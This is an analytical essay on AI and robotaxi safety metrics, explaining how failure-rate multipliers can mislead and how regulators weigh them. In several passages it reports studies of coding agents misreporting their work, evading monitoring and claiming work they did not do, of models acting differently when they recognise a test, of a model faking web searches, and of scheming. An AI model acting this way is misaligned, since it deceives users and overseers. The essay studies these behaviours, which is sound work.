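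Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The original model's rate of harmful answers is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

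It also showed that the rates are very sensitive to wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but an ordinary paraphrase raised it to 19%. The lower estimate is hard to check, because a sample of 10,000 answers would normally contain no harmful ones, but the 19% is easy to confirm. A developer who tests only one version of each request could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of about 200,000.

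In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. To check their accuracy, they chose events whose true probability they could calculate another way, mostly the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short text. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates on the small model GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using 128 samples per estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining. Their method repeatedly shifts computation towards unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event.

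An estimate with an error of a factor of 16 can still distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand tasks from one in a billion, but it is far too imprecise to show that one version is five times safer than another. Researchers can measure less rare failures much more precisely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) searches for inputs on which models tend to fail, then corrects for that selection. It estimates failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1%. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Random testing would need roughly 40 million trials to estimate a rate of 0.025% as precisely.

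Most of these methods require access to a model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial model don't have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It estimates the probability of a severe failure in stages, for example by first finding the prompts with the worst 10% of results, then searching near those for worse ones, and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers that waste computing power.

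The prompts in this study are strings of word fragments that a formula generates, not requests from users. Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how common the behaviour is in use. They mention that OpenAI's simulations of real use, which have realistic prompts, lose precision when failures are very rare. A customer could use the staged method to compare two models on the same artificial prompts, but couldn't use the result to predict how many failures to expect when its own staff use a model.

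## From test results to the number of incidents in use

To predict how many incidents to expect, a customer needs results from a test that resembles their own use, plus estimates of how many chances to fail each task contains and how much people will use the system. Any of these factors can make the reduction in incidents smaller than a multiplier suggests, and some can turn it into an increase.

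### Hard prompts and ordinary conversations

Developers often build safety tests from prompts that an earlier model handled badly. This makes failures common enough to count, but it also favours the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of all prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model fails 100% of the time and the new one about 1%, so the new model appears about 100 times safer even though the two are equally safe.

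OpenAI chose the test cases for its October 2025 mental health update in roughly this way. This may partly explain why the multiplier was 9.1 on the test but only 2.9 in OpenAI's estimate for real traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's hard prompts with a method that replays ordinary conversations. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grading model on its real conversations to check the forecast.

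The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and froze a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone looked at the real outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two errors in the comparison figures.

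The published rates allow us to follow one upgrade, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, from the test to real use:

| Category | Multiplier on hard prompts | Multiplier in simulation | Multiplier in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 7.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Sexual content | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
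| Violence | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Self-harm | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.2 looked safer on the hard prompts in all eight categories. In real use, disallowed sexual content rose by two thirds, from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies, and the two largest multipliers shrank to 1.3 and 2.1. The simulation came much closer on those two, but it also missed the rise in sexual content, and its figure for self-harm was far too high. (Several of these rates rest on few events. Five per 100,000 is about ten replies in a sample of 200,000, so the smaller differences may be chance.)

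Across the three upgrades, the real rate of a category changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them and the simulation in 12. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the test recorded no failures for any model and therefore predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts, and the simulation got all four right while the hard prompts got two. If we include smaller changes, the gap narrows, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

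### Where the simulation fell short

A developer could also forecast without any testing, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than this assumption overall (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but made large errors in some of the others. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

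The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a multiplier of 6.5, but the behaviour became three times more common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

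*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. With an error of that size, the method can distinguish 10 failures per 100,000 from 100 per 100,000, but the error could hide a real multiplier of 1.5 or produce a false one. According to the summary, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so estimating the rate of the worst failures requires the rare-event methods in the previous section.

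The office agent's buyer would learn little from these forecasts, because the sample excludes business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. Agents are also harder to replay, since letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' responses. Once it had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This realism should help make forecasts accurate but doesn't guarantee that they will be.

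Outsiders can't replay private conversations. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### When a model recognises the test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and the worry is that it behaves better than it would in use.

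Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, where all six models did worse in agent safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. A multiplier between two models could therefore partly reflect which one guesses the test's purpose correctly.

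Anthropic's latest models raise the same difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's system card, which reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe.

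OpenAI no longer relies on one kind of evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers search for bad behaviour. Deployment simulation is part of the monitoring, while a multiplier from a launch page usually comes from the fixed tests.

### Rates in real coding sessions

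Researchers can avoid the problem of unrealistic tests by measuring failures in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from staff at Zhang's organisation, Transluce, which researches AI behaviour. A language model judged whether the agent had oversold its success or evaded monitoring, for example by adding code to a project without the required approval. It marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

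| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Evading monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of overselling is about 18 times higher in one group than in the other, a larger gap than most developers claim between two generations of models. The two groups probably differed in their users, tasks and models. Zhang warns against using these data to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. A company that used either column to predict the rate among its own programmers could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

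Benchmarks can produce much higher figures. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of runs the agent did not open all the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. So roughly half of all runs had an undisclosed omission, compared with 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The definitions differ, since an agent can leave a file unread without meeting Zhang's standard for a severe case, so the gap doesn't measure how unrealistic the benchmark is. But it does show that multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by a number of users is not a sound way to estimate incidents.

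### Repeated attempts

Tests usually report failures per attempt, but many uses involve a long series of attempts in which one failure is enough to do the damage. If *p* is the failure rate per attempt, *k* independent attempts all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as in the rule of three, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a new version lowers the failure rate per attempt from 5% to 1%:

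| Attempts | At least one failure, old version | At least one failure, new version | Safety multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 39.5% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 1.6 |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.01 |

To be five times safer over 100 attempts, the new version would need a failure rate of about 0.22% per attempt, 23 times lower than the old one. The actual change raises the chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure from 0.6% to 37%, so a vendor could also describe the new version as "62 times more likely" to finish cleanly.

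The expected number of failures still falls fivefold, from 5 to 1 per 100 attempts. This is the relevant figure if the attempts are separate letters and each bad one costs $20. The table applies when the first failure does most of the harm, as when an agent leaks a password or an attacker needs to get past a safeguard only once.

Longer tasks can cancel out a lower failure rate per step. An old agent that fails at 5% of steps has a 40% chance of at least one failure in a ten-step task. A new agent that fails at 1% of steps has the same chance in a 51-step task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had added safeguards.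 A test of short tasks can't measure how often such failures occur in long ones.

#### When attempts are not independent

Independence is often a poor assumption. If a system always fails on the same 5% of requests and never on the others, the risk is still 5% after 100 attempts at the same request. If its successor always fails on 1% of requests and never on the others, the multiplier stays at 5 however many attempts are made.

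The two versions may also differ in how their failures are spread. Suppose the old version always fails on the same 5% of requests, while the new one has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. The new version is five times safer on a single attempt. But an attacker who repeats one request 100 times succeeds 5% of the time against the old version and 63% of the time against the new one, so the new version is almost 13 times less safe against this attacker.

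Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that, for every model, agents can solve substantially more tasks in at least one of several tries than they solve every time. This difference would not exist if the task alone decided the outcome.

The risk also depends on the request. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of Angell and colleagues' harmful requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. If the answers had been independent and every request had carried the same risk, about 84 answers per request would have been enough to reach 74%.

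Dependence can also make results worse than the formula predicts. An attacker can learn from each refusal and change the wording, which raises *p* from one attempt to the next. An agent that misreads a file may repeat the mistake in every later step. A developer can measure these effects by running each task many times, at the length of real tasks, and reporting the share of whole tasks with at least one failure.

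### Growth in use

A lower failure rate reduces the number of incidents only if use grows by less than the multiplier:

incidents after / incidents before = growth in use / safety multiplier

If customers used the new version of the office agent 20 times as much as the old one, with the same mix of tasks, total failures would rise by about half despite the multiplier of 13.4. Irreversible failures would rise 40-fold because their rate has doubled.

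OpenAI's 65% to 80% reduction in inadequate replies is a real case in which use grew. In October 2025, the company estimated what share of its weekly users showed signs of serious distress or dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these shares into people, based on about 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, as OpenAI told reporters according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026. If the shares have stayed the same, the groups have grown by half:

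| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, October 2025 | People a week, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

OpenAI calls the shares rough estimates. The groups also overlap, so adding the shares would count some people twice. It is also easy to confuse a share of users with a share of conversations. heise's *ChatGPT* describes the 0.15% as a share of conversations but then multiplies it by the number of users, which would be right only if everybody had one conversation a week.

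The reduction corresponds to a multiplier of 2.9 to 5, and use grew 1.5-fold, so the number of inadequate replies should still have fallen. Suppose that before the update, one in ten of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania received an inadequate reply in a given week, or 56,000 people. A 65% reduction leaves 19,600, which growth raises to 29,400. An 80% reduction leaves 11,200, which growth raises to 16,800. The net fall is 48% to 70%, compared with 65% to 80% without growth. Growth would cancel the smaller reduction if ChatGPT reached about 2.3 billion weekly users, and the larger one if it reached 4 billion.

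The one-in-ten rate is invented, because neither the percentage reduction nor the scores OpenAI published for its hard prompts give the original rate in real traffic. The calculation also assumes that people use ChatGPT as much as before and that the many models OpenAI has released since October 2025 kept the improvement.

Growth in use doesn't always add risk, because some of the new use replaces something more dangerous. By Waymo's figures, a million robotaxi miles prevent 3.10 injury crashes if they replace human driving, but add 0.67 if nobody would otherwise have driven them. Total crashes fall if the share of robotaxi miles that replace human driving is larger than the relative risk, which is 0.18 for Waymo. They would therefore fall slightly even if four fifths of its miles were new. For a chatbot, the equivalent question is what a person in distress would have done without it, which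 a comparison between two versions of ChatGPT can't show.

### Freedom given to a safer system

People may also respond to a safer system by watching it less. Suppose the old agent gets a certain kind of action wrong 1% of the time, and a human reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, so 0.1% get through. The new agent gets only 0.2% wrong, and the company stops reviewing its work. Twice as many mistakes now get through, although the agent itself is five times safer. Removing a check that catches a share *c* of mistakes multiplies the number that get through by 1/(1 − *c*). The new system's safety multiplier has to be larger than that for fewer mistakes to get through than before, so if the reviewer caught 90%, it has to exceed 10.

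Users give coding agents more freedom over time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reported that new users of the company's agent Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that safer models cause users to relax.

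Users can step in only if they notice the problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) assumes that developers rarely follow each action and often depend on the agent's own account of its work. When an agent admitted to a false report, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded time. A user who never discovers the false report spends no time correcting it and may build on work that was never done.

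Economists have argued for half a century about this kind of response, which they call *risk compensation*. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman noted that, according to engineering studies, American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices that the law required in cars. He found that offsetting effects, including drivers' response to the devices, had cancelled nearly all of this benefit. His data over time suggested that fewer people in cars died but more pedestrians did, though his comparison between states did not show this pattern.

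Later evidence is divided. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied US seat belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. These studies make it unwise to assume either that people's behaviour will stay the same or that it will cancel the whole gain.

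People could become less careful in response to safer AI agents than they do in response to seat belts. A driver may hardly notice a seat belt, but approving an agent's actions takes time every day, and a lower failure rate is an obvious reason to stop. As with the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, the harm may also fall on somebody else, such as a customer whose record the agent deletes.

An agent's operator has an advantage over researchers who study drivers because software can record every approval. The company with the office agent could log which actions a person reviewed before and after the upgrade, and compare the number of mistakes that reached customers. It could also keep reviewing a random sample of actions to estimate how many mistakes the others contain.

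## When a multiplier can support a decision to deploy

Logs can show a company after an upgrade whether more mistakes reached its customers. Before the upgrade, it has to decide from test results. A safety multiplier above 1 is then enough reason to prefer the new system if four conditions hold:

- The new system replaces the old one instead of doing extra work alongside it.
- The amount of use doesn't grow.
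- The mix of tasks stays the same.
- No harm class gets worse, so the new failure rate is no higher than the old one for any group of failures of similar severity and cost.

The proof is short. If each kind of task has its own harm class, as with the office agent, the expected number of failures in a class is:

number of tasks × share of tasks of that kind × failure rate for that kind

Under the four conditions, none of these factors rises, so no class has more failures than before. If we multiply each class's failures by the harm we assign to each one and add up the results, the total can't rise, whatever values we choose. The buyer and the vendor therefore don't have to agree on how harmful a deleted record is. A multiplier above 1 means that at least one class has fewer failures, so expected harm falls unless those failures are harmless.

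The proof assumes that failures in a given class do the same harm on average, whichever system causes them. If the new agent deletes whole folders where the old one deleted single files, these failures belong in separate classes. The failure rates must also count only failures that remain after human review and other checks, as the company will actually run them.

Suppose the vendor repairs the new office agent so that it botches 5 irreversible actions a month instead of 20. It now does better than the old version in every class. The table shows the effect of dropping one condition at a time, using the same costs as before ($20, $500 and $200,000).

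| Condition dropped | What the company does | Multiplier per task | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives the repaired version all the old version's work | 13.6 | 0.44 |
| Replacement | Keeps the old version and gives the repaired one a million extra tasks | 13.6 | 1.44 |
| Same exposure | Gives the repaired version three times as much work | 13.6 | 1.33 |
| Same task mix | Gives it 10,000 irreversible actions instead of 1,000, and 9,000 fewer drafts | 13.2 | 3.60 |
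| No worse class | Installs the unrepaired version | 13.4 | 1.49 |

The multiplier barely changes, while the harm ratio varies by a factor of eight. With three times as much work, the number of failures still falls by more than three quarters, but expected harm rises if use grows more than 2.3-fold.

When a condition fails, harm does not necessarily rise, but the company has to calculate the harm ratio instead of relying on the multiplier. It may also need a different baseline. For example, if employees used to handle the 9,000 additional irreversible actions and botched 1% of them, the repaired agent's rate of 0.5% is an improvement.

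The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because chance can make a class look worse. In the IIHS study of robotaxis, Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, a result that Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) put in its headline. Waymo had driven few miles there, so the result doesn't show that its cars are worse than human drivers in Austin. Under a strict reading, though, the fourth condition would fail because of that one noisy figure.

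Medical researchers handle this problem with *non-inferiority trials*. Before the trial, they set a margin for the largest deterioration they would tolerate, and accept the new treatment only if the whole confidence interval stays within it. After one month, the repaired agent has had 5 irreversible failures and the original has had 10. The 95% interval for the relative risk runs from 0.17 to 1.46, so the repair could have made irreversible failures more frequent. After three months at the same rates, the interval is 0.27 to 0.93, and the company can be fairly confident that the repair hasn't made them more frequent.

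### Better than the alternative, and good enough

Even when all four conditions hold, the comparison shows only which of two systems to prefer, and both may be too dangerous to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety engineers reduce a risk as far as they can and then record the *residual risk* that remains. A named duty holder decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. One of the paper's examples is a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a multiplier of more than 10, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

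*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, taken from international standards, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any particular risk. This order matters because a developer that follows it can't choose its criteria after seeing which ones its model meets.

Railway engineers in Europe have long used three such criteria:

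| Rule | What it requires of a new system | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") | A total risk no higher than that of the existing system | Relative |
| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | No more than 1 added death per 100,000 people a year | Absolute |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Every further safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit | Neither, though often combined with an absolute limit |

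GAMAB comes from France and amounts to requiring a multiplier of at least 1 on total risk. It is weaker than the four conditions because *globalement* ("overall") lets a system get worse in one respect if it improves enough in another.

The German MEM criterion starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among older children. It allows a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of that rate, on the reasoning that each person is exposed to many such systems at once.

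GAMAB and MEM can give opposite results. At the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, someone who travels 10,000 miles a year by car faces a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 9,200, which is 11 times the MEM ceiling. This estimate is rough because the rate includes people outside the car. For that traveler, a robotaxi as dangerous as a human driver would pass GAMAB but fail MEM, and would need a multiplier of 11 to pass both. But for someone who rides only 500 miles a year, the same robotaxi would stay within the MEM ceiling.

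ALARP, a rule from British law, compares a system with the same system plus one more safeguard, so a company can't satisfy it by pointing to a worse predecessor. Suppose the company could hire a person for $30,000 a month to approve all 1,000 irreversible actions of the repaired office agent, and this person would catch 90% of the mistakes. That would prevent 4.5 failures, saving $900,000. ALARP therefore requires the reviewer, even though the agent without one is already safer than the old version. British regulators also set an upper limit on risk, above which the cost of reducing a risk can't justify accepting it.

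### The case for accepting a modest multiplier

Strict criteria can also cause harm if people keep using something more dangerous in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared three policies that would allow automated cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. As multipliers, these thresholds are 1.1, 4 and 10.

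In simplified form, their model calculates road deaths in each year as:

deaths with human drivers only × (1 − *a* + *a* × *r*)

Here *a* is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and *r* is their relative risk. Both change over time, as the fleet grows and the cars improve. Kalra and Groves ran the model under many assumptions about how quickly they would change. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all cases, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in every case they examined, often by more than half a million.

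For example, suppose human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Over its first decade, a fleet of self-driving cars deployed early drives an average of 20% of all miles, with an average relative risk of 0.5. It saves 40,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4,000 lives a year, or 40,000 over the decade. Waiting ten years would save none of those lives, and the cars introduced after the wait would still need time to spread.

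The argument is strong for a car that replaces human driving, but a regulator would struggle to apply its lowest threshold. RAND had earlier estimated that demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles. A 10% reduction would take about four times as many, because the distance grows with the inverse square of the difference. Nobody can verify a 10% reduction before the cars are on the road, so in practice a regulator would have to trust other evidence or wait for a much larger multiplier, which takes fewer miles to demonstrate.

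The model also includes only the total number of deaths, not who dies. Suppose a new system reduces annual deaths from 100 to 60, but deaths among passengers fall from 80 to 20 while deaths among pedestrians rise from 20 to 40. GAMAB would allow this. Pedestrians could reasonably object that their risk doubles even though they don't get the rides. If we treat each group of victims as a separate harm class, the system fails the fourth condition. Waymo's published figures for city streets meet this condition, because they show fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than the human benchmark.

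Losing public trust could undo the gains from an early start. In the invented example, suppose that after ten years the cars have a relative risk of 0.1 and drive half of all miles, saving 18,000 lives a year. If a scandal from the early years then kept them off the road for more than about 27 months, the lives lost would outnumber the 40,000 saved in the first decade. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that a company wanting to expand has to be "magnitudes safer". He also thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limitations, including their reliance on remote staff. Such openness would sacrifice far less of the early gains than delaying deployment would.

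Automated systems can also fail in ways that people rarely do. A software fault can recur in any car in the fleet that meets the same situation, whereas one human driver's mistake is little guide to what the next driver will do. An average from miles without that triggering situation can't reveal the fault.

### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

In November 2026, a regulator had to weigh such a fault against excellent average figures. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

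On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department called this driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept driving on ordinary streets.

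Waymo's 82% and 95% reductions do little to answer the DMV's concern. They come from ordinary streets and exclude freeways, so the condition about the task mix fails. They also count only crashes, so a car that enters a work zone and hits nobody adds nothing to its crash rate, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. Three entries without a collision do not show that such entries are safe. Even if the three had been independent, they would be compatible with a collision in as many as 63% of cases. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may not describe the present system.

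To apply GAMAB, the DMV would need to know how often human drivers enter closed work zones and how often both kinds of driver crash on freeways. Waymo's published comparison covers neither. ALARP is easier to apply, because restricting one kind of road only makes some trips longer and leaves the service running where the evidence for it is good. The DMV also had grounds to doubt that a quick fix would work. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrective actions had already followed similar incidents on 18 May. According to Potter, Waymo filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. The company gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and the problem returned.

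Barring Waymo's cars from freeways may still increase total harm. Some passengers will now travel on the same freeways in cars with human drivers, and if Waymo's cars crash less there, those trips have become more dangerous. That would be an argument for a narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off stretches with roadworks, provided Waymo can reliably learn where those are. The DMV has instead asked Waymo to prove that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A freeway crash multiplier wouldn't meet that requirement, but it would show how much more dangerous those trips have become.

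### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had also published favourable ratios before California stopped its driverless operations. In April 2023, it reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. In September, it raised these figures to 65% and 74%, using a new benchmark of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. The benchmark came from the study that had estimated a human crash rate several times higher than Waymo's researchers did.

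On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide two days later.

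A person who had just hit a pedestrian would normally stop and look. The car instead made a severe injury worse with a manoeuvre that would have been sensible after a minor bump. Cruise's ratios couldn't have ruled out such a failure. Even a million miles without a serious injury would be compatible with a true rate of 3 serious-injury crashes per million miles, almost eight times Waymo's benchmark of 0.39 for human drivers in San Francisco.

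The ratios also depended on Cruise's own account of its crashes. Once the DMV believed that the company had misled it about one crash, it had less reason to rely on the company's account of the others. (What companies must disclose is a matter for reporting rules.)

The DMV had reacted to a single event before. According to a paper from the California Assembly, it revoked a permit from another company, Pony.ai, soon after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV did not need to show in any of these cases that a company's cars crashed more often than people do. A regulator that acts on specific faults will sometimes stop a system that saves lives on average, but it can act before enough people have been hurt to change the average.

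### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, includes a relative test. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on one *systemic risk*, such as help with biological weapons. The developer then doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk.

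The new model has to meet several conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

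The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. These conditions are stricter than GAMAB because a large improvement in one respect can't compensate for a new danger in another. They resemble the requirement that no harm class gets worse, applied to one risk at a time.

The reference model must also have either passed the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. If the reference model was fully assessed, the comparison relies on an earlier judgement about total risk, but nobody may ever have made that judgement for an older model. The developer must also know the reference model well, which in practice favours its own models and makes this provision quite different from a promise to be safer than a competitor.

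Negligible increases in risk can still add up. If each new model became the reference for the next and each added 3% to the risk, the tenth new model would carry 34% more risk than the original. Comparing every model with the same fully assessed reference avoids this.

### Absolute thresholds and Anthropic's risk report

An absolute threshold sets a limit on risk itself. Suppose a government allows each developer a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A developer that reduces its risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 has a multiplier of 5 but is still at twice the limit. Another whose risk rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 500,000 has a multiplier of 0.5 and is well below the limit. If ten developers each use their full allowance, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, so a government that wants to limit the total has to divide that limit among them. MEM similarly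 limits each technical system to a twentieth of natural mortality.

The difficulty is measuring the risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies define risk thresholds, which are more principled than limits on what a model can do. But they considered risk estimates too unreliable to determine release decisions directly. They recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon, and use risk thresholds to help set them.

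Feakins and colleagues also note that if a threat to humanity's survival counts as an infinite harm, even a negligible probability makes the expected harm infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer stop adding safeguards once the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ALARP alone seems insufficient, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. A limit on the probability would avoid the problem, but someone would have to justify the number.

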